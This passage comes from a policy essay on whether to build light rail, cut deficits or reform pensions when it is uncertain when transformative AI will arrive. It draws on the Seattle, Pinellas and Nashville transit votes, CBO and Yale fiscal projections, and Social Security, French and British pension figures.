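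Voters approved ST3 despite this argument, although it may have changed some votes. The programme has since run into trouble for other reasons. In May 2026 Sound Transit adopted a revised plan to deal with a $34.5 billion shortfall over the next twenty years. The plan funds construction of the Ballard line only as far as Seattle Center, a few miles short of Ballard, and postpones car parks and several bus and commuter-rail improvements. Lynnwood Times' *Somers, Franklin, and Parshall secure Everett Link in new Sound Transit 3* (2026) puts the plan's cost at $57.5 billion. The region expects to pay slightly more than the original figure for less railway, though the two totals may not be in the same year's dollars.

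Sound Transit blames inflation, writing in *Eight things to know about the updated ST3 System Plan* that prices rose as much in the past six years as in the previous twenty. Inflation can't be the whole explanation, because twenty years of it at 3 percent would raise a price by about 80 percent. Pagel (2026), in *Ballard Link Community Forum*, reports that the estimate for the West Seattle line quadrupled before managers cut $2 billion from it.

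The ballot plan promised trains to West Seattle in 2030 and Ballard in 2035. KIRO 7's *West Seattle light rail expansion delayed another 3 years* (2026) reports that the West Seattle date is now 2035. Trains could reach Ballard in 2042 if Sound Transit finds the money by 2033, or around 2060 if it doesn't, according to Seattle City Council's *Sound Transit announces timeline for building light rail to Ballard*.

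### Nashville, 2018 and 2024

Nashville's 2018 transit plan included 26 miles of light rail on five lines, a tunnel under the city centre and better buses. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Nashville voters reject $5.4 billion transit plan* puts the total at about $9 billion, including debt and maintenance. Badger's *Pave Over the Subway?* (2018), in *The New York Times*, reports that opponents in Nashville, Detroit and Indianapolis argued that trains and buses would soon look antiquated. Nashville voters rejected the plan by 64 percent to 36.

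TransitCenter, a foundation that promotes public transport, has published two accounts of the defeat. The pamphlet *Robot Cars vs. Transit* blames the loss partly on driverless-car "propaganda" from the Koch brothers, who funded conservative campaigns. Accuardi's *Derailed* (2019), a much longer study based on more than forty interviews, identifies three main mistakes, none involving driverless cars. The mayor's team consulted too few people, alienated the Black voters it was relying on, and rushed. The mayor also resigned over a scandal two months before the vote.

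The longer study is more convincing, because TransitCenter had paid for a poll to help the plan's supporters and would have found it easier to blame its opponents. Still, polls in the months before the vote showed more than 70 percent support for higher transit taxes, so the opposition campaign, including its claims about new technology, may have contributed to the loss.

Nashville voted again in November 2024, and about two-thirds of voters approved the city's proposal for a half-cent sales tax to fund a $3.1 billion programme of buses, pavements and traffic signals, with no light rail. By July 2026 bus ridership was growing, though *Bus System Sees Growing Ridership 18 Months After Referendum* (Motycka, 2026) reports that officials credited fuel prices and free fares for some riders.

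### The forecasts and the cars

Forecasts at the time varied widely. Badger wrote in 2018 that useful driverless cars were two years away, or ten, or thirty. The table compares some of the forecasts from these debates with the situation in late 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Brandes, state senator, 2014 | Technology transforms mass transit by 2029–2034 | Too early to say |
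| Sven Beiker, Stanford engineer, 2014 | Driverless networks in city centres by 2020, motorway driving after 2029 | City centres took longer, motorways less time |
| Bryan Mistele, Inrix, 2016 | ST3 largely obsolete before completion, around 2041 | Too early to say |
| Randal O'Toole, Cato Institute, 2018 | By 2030 most transit agencies exist mainly to pay off debt | Looks unlikely |
| Tina Quigley, Las Vegas transport commission, 2018 | Some benefits within ten years, none within five | Roughly right |

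Sceptics made mistakes too. In 2014 a reader of Human Transit, a blog by the transport consultant Jarrett Walker, told other readers that they would probably not see a driverless car in their lifetimes.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, now serves 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). They include Tampa, across the bay from Pinellas. Service there opened to the public in September, three years before the start of Brandes's range. Waymo also serves Nashville, where it expanded in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

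Waymo has about 4,000 cars. It wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). California's regulator publishes the most detailed figures on Waymo's service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier.

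If rides kept growing by 50 percent a year, there would be about 2 million a day in California by 2035, when West Seattle's trains are due to start. Mistele's prediction could look much better then than it does now. But growth has been uneven. Waymo gave 3 percent fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, after it stopped using motorways for more than two months.

O'Toole predicted that transit agencies would become "zombie agencies" that collected taxes to repay old loans, and his prediction has only four years left to come true. According to Sound Transit's *Behind the budget* (2026), debt payments and related expenses will take $425 million of the agency's $3.9 billion budget for 2027, and construction will take $2.3 billion. Sound Transit, Seattle's agency, may be unusually active, but it is far from what he described.

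### Years of service gained and lost

By rejecting its plan, Pinellas has so far lost at most about three years of train service, and perhaps none if construction had been as slow as Seattle's. It has lost more bus service. The plan would have given the bus and rail agency about $100 million more a year, and its buses could have started to improve long before 2024. Nobody was forecasting that driverless taxis would fill that gap in 2016 or 2018. (Residents also kept the money, which they could spend on something else.)

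Nashville waited six and a half years for a plan that voters would accept. Its residents lost some bus improvements in the meantime, although the 2018 plan would have funded less than a fifth of the extra bus service that the transit agency's long-range plan recommended. Surveys for that long-range plan had found that existing riders were the least keen on its emphasis on light rail and wanted better buses. The city may therefore have gained from waiting, but it learned mostly about its voters.

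ST3 has given Seattle little extra service in ten years. Its only rail extension in use is a short one to downtown Redmond, which opened in 2025. The rail crossing of Lake Washington that opened in 2026 came from an earlier ballot measure, as PSRC's *ST3 System Plan Update* (2026) shows. Three rapid bus lines should open in 2028 and 2029. Most of the service that Seattle would have lost with a no vote would come in the 2030s and 2040s, when driverless cars will probably be much more common. Each rail delay therefore strengthens Mistele's argument, whether or not his other claims were right.

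The most reasonable opponents wanted cities to wait until they knew more. Frank Chen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Badger: "Don't build a light rail system now. Please, please, please, please don't." He said nobody understood the economics of self-driving cars because nobody had used them yet. He was appealing to option value, and his argument doesn't depend on when the cars arrive.

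Eight years later, the cars clearly work, but it is less clear that they can be as cheap as a bus, which was the point of Chen's argument. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and its remote staff have to help a car about four times in every hundred rides. A project that loses 4 percent of its remaining value each year would have lost 28 percent over those eight years. In the previous section's invented example, waiting is worth that loss if it settles the question, but not if the evidence points to the right answer only three times out of four. Cities that took Chen's advice in 2018 are still closer to the second case.

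### Whether cars can replace trains

Walker's objection to the driverless-car argument doesn't depend on when the cars arrive. In Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities*, he argues that dense cities are short of space and that no technology can change the size of a car. A bus holds 60 people and a train holds hundreds, and the street doesn't have enough room to carry them all in separate cars.

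Published capacity figures mostly support him. Badger says a motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour and that driverless cars might quadruple that. The table assumes 1.5 people in each car, as the blogger Brent White does in a calculation quoted in Streetsblog USA's *No, Driverless Cars Won't Make Transit Obsolete*.

| Use of the lane | People per hour |
|---|---|
| Private vehicles, TransitCenter's figure | 600–1,600 |
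| Cars on a motorway today | 3,000 |
| Driverless cars at four times today's flow | 12,000 |
| The same, with 48 percent of cars empty | About 6,300 |
| Buses or trains with their own right of way | 10,000–25,000 |
| The best rail systems | More than 50,000 |

In the width of one traffic lane, the best railways can therefore carry about as many people in an hour as Waymo carries in a day in all of California. But a full motorway lane of driverless cars could match the lower end of the range for buses and trains, if it really carried four times as many cars and few of them were empty. TransitCenter's much lower figure for private vehicles seems closer to the capacity of an ordinary city street, where cars stop for traffic lights and pedestrians.

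Sound Transit's spokesman predicted in 2016 that empty cars would be a problem. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second. The table may exaggerate the effect on the busiest lanes, because many empty cars at rush hour would be driving the other way to pick someone up. The share of empty miles could also fall as the service matures, as it had been doing before this summer.

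How much driverless cars would have to increase street capacity depends on the city. One of Walker's readers pointed out that in his city, half of the people travelling downtown at rush hour went by car. Driverless cars would only have to double that capacity to carry everyone, and he expected them to quadruple it. Another reader, a traffic engineer, gave figures for a busy junction in inner London, where each cycle of the traffic lights lets through 200 to 300 people in buses and 30 to 50 in cars and taxis. To replace the buses, cars there would have to carry about seven times as many people as they do now.

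Central Seattle falls in between. White says that 35 percent of people there travel by public transport, which uses 10 percent of the space. If everyone else goes by car, each car traveller takes up nearly five times as much room as each transit passenger. Quadrupling the capacity of car lanes would almost close that gap on average, though not on the most crowded routes. Walker gives another reason for doubt in a passage reproduced in Streetsblog Chicago's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism*. He argues that people travel more when travel gets easier, and the extra trips could use up whatever space the technology saves.

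Uber's head of transport policy also told Badger that no system of driverless cars could be more efficient than the New York subway. Uber had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite, although it also wanted cities to keep traffic from getting worse for its cars.

Walker concedes that driverless taxis will probably do better than buses in spread-out suburbs. Pinellas may be closer to that case than its supporters admitted. It is the most densely populated county in Florida, but in 2014 only 1.6 percent of its residents took public transport to work, and the average commute was 23 minutes. A consultants' study of neighbouring Hillsborough County found that its buses could gain many more riders before light rail would make sense. After driverless cars arrive, a train line could therefore keep much of its value in central Seattle but quite little in Pinellas.

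The argument about street space also depends on people continuing to travel to crowded places. American transit ridership fell by about half in 2020, and by 2024 it had recovered to only about four-fifths of its 2019 level. The pandemic kept people at home, and many office workers then continued to work there for part of the week; driverless cars had almost no effect. AI that automated office jobs could also empty commuter trains, however little space the trains take up. Estimates of a railway's value after transformative AI should therefore give more weight to whether people will still commute than to competition from other vehicles.

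### Regret from building and from waiting

The Pinellas railway shows how much each mistake might have cost. Suppose it had opened on time for $1.6 billion, and its benefits had exceeded its running costs by $100 million a year, an invented figure. If driverless cars made it worthless in 2034, the end of Brandes's range, its ten years of service would have been worth $1 billion. Thirty years of service would have been worth $3 billion. The table gives the regret for each case, which is the shortfall from the best choice, ignoring interest. Waiting here means never building the line, and a county that built it later would lose less.

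| Choice | Cars early: line worthless from 2034 | Cars late: line runs for thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Build | $0.6 billion | None |
| Wait | None | $1.4 billion |

On these figures, building the railway has the higher expected value if there is more than a 30 percent chance that the cars come late. If half of the railway's yearly benefit survived their arrival, as it might in a denser place, building would be the better choice whether the cars came early or late.

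But the result is very sensitive to construction costs. If the railway cost 50 percent more, the two regrets would swap, and building would make sense only if the chance of late cars were at least 70 percent. If it cost twice as much, it would lose money even over thirty years. Seattle's experience makes such overruns plausible, and Denver's rail programme had already gone from $4.7 billion to $7.4 billion by 2014, according to the campaign against the Pinellas plan. The risk of overspending was a better argument for that campaign than the pony express.

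Pinellas and Nashville show part of the loss from waiting when self-driving cars come late, mainly in bus service. Seattle is so far a case of building when the cars come late, but it has spent much more than it expected and most of the benefits are still to come. There is no evidence yet for the cases where the cars come early, because driverless taxis haven't replaced a railway in any of the three places. The West Seattle line can't provide any until at least 2035.

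Ballard may give a better test of waiting, because Sound Transit is committing to the line there in stages. It has funded the full design, hopes to start buying land on the unfunded stretch by 2030, and needs the rest of the construction money by 2033. Cunningham (2026), in *What's the latest on light rail expansion to Ballard?*, puts the funding gap at $7 billion to $9 billion. By 2033, the agency will have seven more years of evidence on how many people use robotaxis, what they pay, and whether the cars improve or worsen Seattle's traffic.

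## Government debt and expected AI growth

A government can bet on AI without explicitly deciding to, by running large deficits in the hope that growth will make the debt easy to service. Raising taxes or cutting spending early is a long-horizon investment, because people feel the loss immediately while the benefits of a smaller debt build up over decades. If AI makes everyone much richer in the meantime, the sacrifice may have been unnecessary.

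Economists have studied this bet most closely in the United States. Federal debt was about 99 percent of GDP in late 2025, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that it will reach 175 percent by 2056 under current law, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

### How growth changes the debt ratio

A richer country can carry more debt, so economists usually measure debt as a share of GDP. Each year that share changes by roughly

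Change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The growth rate here includes inflation. The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest payments, minus revenue, as a share of GDP.

MNI's *CBO Projects Rising US Deficits On Interest Costs* puts 2026 revenue at 17.5 percent of GDP and spending at 23.3 percent, including 3.3 percent for interest, so the primary deficit is 2.5 percent. Debt is about as large as GDP, so the average interest rate is also about 3.3 percent. CBO expects real growth of 1.8 percent a year, which is 3.8 percent in nominal terms if inflation is 2 percent. The ratio of debt to GDP therefore rises by (3.3 − 3.8) × 1 + 2.5, or 2 percentage points a year.

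If AI added half a point to growth and nothing else changed, the debt-to-GDP ratio would rise by 1.5 points a year. But interest rates would probably rise, because companies would borrow heavily to build data centres and people who expected to be richer might save less. If the average rate on government debt rose by half a point, it would cancel the gain from faster growth. That would take years, because the government pays the new rate only on new borrowing and on old debt as it replaces it. The primary deficit would also change, since revenue and spending don't grow at the same speed as the economy.

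### Who expects AI to solve the problem

Elon Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive in 2025, has called AI and robotics "the only thing that can solve for the debt situation." Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said, "The budget may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth." The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, published a chart titled *AI could solve the US fiscal problem* (2025). Riedl (2026) quotes Musk and Amodei in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* and disagrees with them.

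Administration officials have been more specific about growth than about debt. Lawder and Cowan report that officials projected growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, citing investment in factories and AI data centres. According to AEI, a think tank, the administration expects growth of 3 percent a year over the longer run. At that rate, the debt ratio would still rise by 0.8 percentage points a year if interest rates and the primary deficit stayed the same.

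Apollo's chart uses one of eight scenarios from CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025). CBO's main projection at the time had debt reaching 156 percent of GDP in 2055. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports that debt would instead be 113 percent if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year. That would keep debt roughly stable relative to the economy but wouldn't reduce it.

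Worse economic conditions than expected could be just as damaging. In another of the eight scenarios, interest rates rise by an extra 0.05 percentage points each year, and debt passes 200 percent of GDP. CBO's 2024 edition also included a scenario in which productivity grew half a percentage point more slowly than expected, which took debt to 211 percent of GDP by 2054, according to American Action Forum.

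### Why debt falls even when people lose their jobs

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from CBO's newer projection that federal debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056, and add four versions of an AI boom. In three of them, AI raises the growth of total factor productivity from 1.1 to 1.6 percent a year. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from more workers or capital, and it roughly measures technological progress. In one of the three versions, everyone shares the extra income proportionally. In another, it goes only to the richest fifth of people. In the third, it also goes to the richest fifth, and about 3 million people are out of work at any given time.

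In the harshest version, productivity growth reaches 2.1 percent, but 6 percent of workers lose their jobs permanently and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The table compares these results with those of CBO and the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre.

| Scenario | Year | Debt without the AI boom | Debt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO: productivity growth half a point faster | 2055 | 156% | 113% |
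| Dynan and colleagues: half a point faster, everyone gains | 2056 | 175% | 136% |
| Same growth, only the richest fifth gain | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| Same growth and same winners, 2% of workers lose jobs | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| One point faster, 6% of workers lose jobs, only capital gains | 2056 | 175% | 126% |
| One point faster, workers and owners in the richest fifth gain | 2056 | 175% | 81% |
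| Yale: full employment | 2035 | 118% | 100% |
| Yale: workers leave, modest benefits | 2035 | 118% | 108% |
| Yale: workers leave, generous benefits | 2035 | 118% | 112% |

Debt is lower when millions of people lose their jobs than when everyone gains, partly because Dynan and colleagues assume the job losses don't reduce output, as other people work more or machines take over. The government also collects more tax when the extra income goes to the richest fifth, who pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

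But most of the improvement comes from spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. In the version where everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than CBO projects, and 30 of those points come from slower growth in spending other than interest. Benefits for people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, and fewer people are poor enough to qualify for public health insurance. Dynan and colleagues also assume that budgets such as defence, transport and research rise only with inflation for the first ten years, then take another five to start growing as fast as GDP. By 2056 that category falls to 4.5 percent of GDP, from 6.1 percent in 2025.

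Congress would have to accept all of this, and its record suggests it wouldn't. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and federal revenue has shown none for six decades. If all non-interest spending kept pace with the economy, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain, and debt would reach about 166 percent of GDP.

The estimates also leave out new help for people who lose their jobs, as well as most of the extra benefits they could claim under existing rules. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that AI growth can improve the budget if the government does nothing about the disruption. He didn't expect that, and said inaction was "not what I would recommend as a citizen." The 126 percent figure is therefore best read as the debt before Congress responds.

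Only the most extreme version, which almost doubles the rate of technological progress, comes close to transformative AI. In the milder versions, AI is useful but transformative AI arrives late. AI could therefore still relieve the budget somewhat if transformative AI is late, but debt would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to well over 120 percent.

CBO's projection already includes a small boost from AI, which adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade. Elmendorf would assume a larger boost, though he doesn't think anyone can know the real number.

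### When income moves from workers to owners

In May 2026, Yale researchers published their first estimates of how an AI productivity surge would affect the fiscal outlook. They assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. If everyone who loses a job finds another, the deficit in 2035 would be 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and debt would stay near today's level, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

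If many people leave the labour force and receive about $5,500 a year each, debt reaches 108 percent. If they receive $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits, it reaches 112 percent. The more generous support therefore adds about 4 points, while the fall in employment and the modest support together add about 8. Helping people back into work could help the budget more than limiting benefits. Elmendorf would also start with training and job placement, partly because those were problems long before AI.

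In July the Yale team examined a shift of income from labour to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* describes a scenario in which the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year while workers' share of income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is then $216 billion higher, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit CBO expects that year. The gain would be roughly twice as large without the shift to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*.

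The top tax rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. These differences are the usual explanation, but they are incomplete because the same profit can be taxed at both of the lower rates. A company that earns $100 pays $21 in tax, and a shareholder who receives the remaining $79 as a taxable gain pays another $18.80, so the government collects almost $40. It usually collects much less because shareholders can postpone selling, many hold shares in retirement accounts, and companies can deduct what they invest.

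Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on ordinary returns from new investment and 28 percent on returns from existing assets and unusually high profits. They average the two and subtract an allowance for evasion, which gives 15 percent. Because this rate is lower, doubling the boost to productivity doesn't reduce debt any further in their harshest version. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains with owners, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below its current level.

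The technology think tank ITIF (2026) considers a large permanent shift very unlikely because it expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier inventions. It therefore advises against redesigning taxes in advance. Its forecast is plausible if AI remains a tool, but less so if AI can also do the new jobs. Brookings describes an extreme case in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving almost no wages or profits to tax.

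### Interest, benefits and longer lives

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036. Effects particular to AI could offset more than half of that gain, including the shift to lightly taxed capital, longer lives, fewer people in work, higher interest rates and an arms race.

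Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that in a highly disruptive scenario, better medicine could leave 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, all entitled to benefits. About 6 million fewer people would be working. Military competition could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade.

The cost of higher interest rates is much less certain. Harris and colleagues put it at about $60 billion by 2036, while Riedl puts it at $240 billion. Riedl assumes that AI raises rates by 0.4 percentage points, near the middle of the range in studies by the IMF and Ernst & Young. Dynan and colleagues expect rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does. If rates didn't rise, debt in the version where everyone gains would be another 12 points lower by 2056.

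Riedl also estimates the net effect on the whole budget. An extra percentage point of productivity growth, the size of the late-1990s technology boom, would bring in $834 billion a year by 2036. Savings in government administration and better tax collection might raise the gain to slightly more than $1 trillion. Support for displaced workers and higher interest rates would offset about half of that. After counting the interest saved by borrowing less, she estimates a net gain of $600 billion, against a projected deficit of $4.4 trillion. Her deficit projection is larger than CBO's $3.1 trillion because she assumes that current policies continue, while CBO follows the law as written.

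New benefits are the hardest part to predict because they depend on what voters demand. Voters are most likely to demand a universal payment in the same kind of boom that is most likely to balance the budget. A payment of $3,000 a year would use up all the new revenue Riedl projects. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a $15,000 payment would cost over $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

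Other forecasters also expect modest help from AI. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* quotes an OECD official who thinks an AI boom that created jobs would lower OECD members' debt in 2036 by 10 percentage points, from about 150 percent of GDP. Auerbach and Gale (2026) conclude that without major policy changes, only quite favourable economic conditions would make American fiscal policy sustainable.

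### Adjusting now or waiting

Like Riedl, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, assumes that current policies continue. It projects debt of 251 percent of GDP in 2056. GAO estimates that holding debt at 100 percent of GDP that year would require 26 percent more revenue or 21 percent less spending starting now, according to CRFB's *GAO Calls for ‘Urgent and Sustained Action’ on National Debt*. If Congress waited until 2037, it would need 42 percent more revenue or 31 percent less spending.

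Over the Treasury's 75-year projection period, spending cuts and tax rises would have to average 4.7 percent of GDP a year if reform began in 2026, the Peterson Foundation reports. The Treasury estimates that a ten-year delay would add 0.9 percentage points to that figure, and a twenty-year delay would add 2.2 points, or roughly $700 billion a year.

These figures make waiting look worse than it is. An adjustment of 4.7 percent of GDP a year for 75 years adds up to about 353 percent of one year's GDP, and 5.6 percent a year for the 65 years after a ten-year delay adds up to 364 percent. The total hardly changes, but people who pay taxes before 2036 avoid the adjustment and everyone afterwards pays more. That might even be fair if AI has made those later taxpayers much richer.

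The estimates leave out the more serious harm because the Treasury Department assumes that fiscal policy doesn't affect GDP. Its report *An Unsustainable Fiscal Path* warns that a long delay could raise interest rates, which would reduce investment and growth. A sudden 42 percent rise in revenue would also do more damage than a smaller rise that people had time to plan for.

| Choice | Large AI boom | No AI boom |
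|---|---|---|
| Adjust now | People gave up income they could have kept, but Congress can cut taxes again | 26% more revenue from now on |
| Wait until 2037 | A much smaller adjustment, perhaps none | 42% more revenue from 2037, and a greater risk of a debt crisis |

Adjusting too early is easier to correct than adjusting too late. A government with little debt can cut taxes or borrow once a boom is clearly under way, while a heavily indebted government without a boom has to raise taxes or cut spending in an economy no richer than expected. Waiting would also remove the need to adjust entirely only if the boom were very large. Riedl calculates that balancing the budget would take productivity growth of about 5.5 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent now. With the half-point boost in most of the scenarios, the debt would still be growing in 2037.

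Low government debt would also keep some of its value after transformative AI arrived. If AI put millions of people out of work and moved income to lightly taxed owners, the government would need to spend heavily before it had worked out how to tax the new wealth. Low debt would help it borrow cheaply, which would then be very useful. Low debt would lose nearly all its value only if AI produced so much revenue that debt stopped mattering, and people would then be rich enough not to mind much having paid unnecessary taxes.

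### The case for borrowing

However, some of today's taxpayers won't live to see the boom. Dynan and colleagues point out that a planner who expects faster growth might want people alive now to share in it, by saving less and consuming more. But faster growth could also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more. They conclude that Congress can't use this kind of analysis to determine whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

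Cutting the deficit can also backfire in a weak economy. Suppose debt equals GDP, the government cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, and the economy shrinks by 1 percent as a result. Tax revenue falls by almost 0.2 percent of GDP, so the government borrows only about 0.8 percent less. Because the economy is also smaller, the debt ratio ends the year slightly higher than without the cut.

The case for aiming for a surplus now depends more on the state of the economy than on AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks governments should borrow in bad times and aim for a small primary surplus in good ones, provided they can do so without hurting the most vulnerable. CBO expects unemployment to stay below 5 percent for the next decade, so by this standard now is a reasonable time to start.

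The stronger case for borrowing is that it can fund projects whose benefits exceed the interest. Suppose the government borrows $100 at 4 percent for a project that raises GDP by $8 a year. At today's average rate of 17.5 cents of revenue per dollar of GDP, the government collects $1.40 a year and pays $4 in interest. The project adds to the deficit, but the country gains twice as much as the interest costs, so it would be a mistake to judge the project only by its effect on debt.

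Spending on railways, research and schooling is also a hedge against late AI, so a government that cuts it to reduce debt weakens one hedge to strengthen another. Trimming a tax break that produces little growth avoids this drawback.

Congress could also pass laws now that respond automatically to later economic conditions. Dynan and colleagues suggest triggers such as public purchases of company shares if capital's share of national income passes a set level. The shares would pay off in the kind of boom that shrinks the tax base. A similar law could schedule a tax rise for the early 2030s and cancel it if the debt ratio had started to fall. People would have years to prepare, and nobody would pay the increase if the boom arrived in time. However, a later Congress could repeal the law before the tax rise took effect.

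## Pensions and ageing populations

Ageing populations cause much of the pressure on government budgets, and most remedies take decades to work. Someone aged 35 now won't retire until about 2056, and a child born next year will probably start work in the late 2040s. If AI has transformed the economy by then, today's higher pension contributions, private savings and payments to encourage births may prove unnecessary.

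### Why growth helps pensions less than expected

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the annual review of America's public pension and disability scheme, explains that the cost as a share of taxable wages is essentially

Cost rate = (beneficiaries × average benefit) / (workers × average taxable earnings)

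The United States had 38 Social Security beneficiaries for every 100 workers in 2025, and the program's trustees expect 54 by 2085. The average benefit is now roughly 40 percent of average taxable earnings. If it stays there, the cost of benefits will rise from about 15 percent of taxable earnings to about 22 percent.

If AI doubles everyone's earnings, the cost stays at 22 percent if benefits double too, but falls to 11 percent if benefits rise only with prices. American benefits are in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024) explains that a new pensioner's first benefit rises with average wages, so that it replaces a constant share of earlier earnings. After that, it rises only with prices. Faster growth therefore helps mainly because wages outgrow the benefits of people who have already retired.

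The Social Security Administration shows how much this is worth. The shortfall in the table is the average gap between the scheme's income and costs over 75 years.

| Real wage growth per year, 2035–2100 | Shortfall, share of taxable wages | Year the combined reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | 5.61% | 2034 |
| 1.14% (main projection) | 4.42% | 2034 |
| 1.74% | 3.27% | 2035 |

Each extra 0.1 percentage points of real wage growth reduces the shortfall by about 0.19 points. At that rate, closing the shortfall would take real wage growth of about 3.5 percent a year for 75 years, three times what the Social Security trustees expect. *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security* (Shin 2025) reports a similar result from a separate model at the University of Pennsylvania. Its main projection already includes some gains from generative AI, and more than doubling those gains closes only about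 4 percent of the shortfall.

Social Security's retirement fund runs out in 2032, when revenue would cover only 78 percent of benefits. Even if the economy, births and immigration all develop favourably, it runs out in 2035. AI would have to raise wages very soon to prevent this. A boom that went mainly to shareholders would do little for the fund, because Social Security gets most of its income from a payroll tax. The Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v 2032* argues that earnings matter more than the number of workers, and that a country with fewer children and longer lives could have a solvent pension scheme if workers earned enough. That is true only if pensions rise more slowly than earnings.

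French pensions rise with prices. The country's official pension council, COR (2026), projects that they would cost 15.3 percent of GDP in 2070 if productivity grew by 0.7 percent a year, 14.5 percent if it grew by 1 percent, and 16.1 percent if it grew by 0.4 percent. COR warns that linking pensions to prices makes the system's finances depend heavily on growth. Pensions would therefore be easier to fund if AI delivers a boom, but harder if it disappoints. Some of the saving in a boom may be unrealistic, because pensioners would fall far behind everyone else and would probably vote for higher pensions.

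Britain does roughly the opposite. Its "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that this will raise state pension spending from 5 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to about 9 percent in 2075–76. Linking the pension to earnings alone would bring the 2075–76 figure down to about 7 percent, and linking it to prices would bring it below 4 percent. Under the triple lock, a wage boom would save Britain little. If AI pushed wages down, pensions would still rise by at least 2.5 percent a year while taxable wages fell.

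Changing the indexing rule, the pension age or the tax base therefore matters more than a modest AI boost. Such a change is also a fairly cheap hedge if a government legislates early. Britain plans to raise its pension age to 68 in 2037–39. Waiting until 2044–45 would cost about £6 billion in today's terms for each year of delay. A later parliament can cancel the increase if AI has made everyone rich, as with the scheduled American tax rise described earlier.

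### If AI helps people live longer

Rapid AI progress could also make pensions more expensive by lengthening lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey comparing slow and rapid AI progress, the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

A simplified example shows how ten more years of life expectancy might affect a pension scheme. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, and everyone starts work at 22, retires at 67 and dies at the same age. If people live to 85, they work for 45 years and are retired for 18, so there are 40 pensioners for every 100 workers. If they live to 95, there are 62. With the average pension at 40 percent of earnings, the cost rises from 16 to 25 percent of wages. Keeping it at 16 percent would mean raising the retirement age to about 74.

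A country with rapid AI progress could easily afford pensions for its ageing population. An extra percentage point of growth each year until 2100 would make the economy about twice as big as it would otherwise be. But a pension scheme that taxes only wages, and raises pensions in line with them, doesn't automatically get a share of the extra output. Having people work until 74 would also help little if AI is doing most of the jobs.

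Official projections show the same conflict on a smaller scale. COR projects that about two and a half extra years of life at age 65 would add 1 percentage point of GDP to French pension spending by 2070, more than the 0.8 points saved by raising productivity growth from 0.7 to 1 percent. In the American projections, a faster fall in death rates increases the shortfall from 4.42 to 5.20 percent of taxable wages, which would cancel about two-thirds of the gain from the highest rate of wage growth in the table.

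Better health could offset some of the cost. In 2024, the Office for Budget Responsibility modelled a healthier and longer-lived Britain and found that government debt would be lower by about 45 percent of GDP after fifty years, because people would work more and need less care. The cost of longer lives therefore depends largely on whether AI also keeps people healthy for longer. Many of the institute's forecasters also expected richer people to gain more years, which would raise Social Security's costs because it pays bigger benefits to people who earned more.

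### Whether to stop saving for retirement

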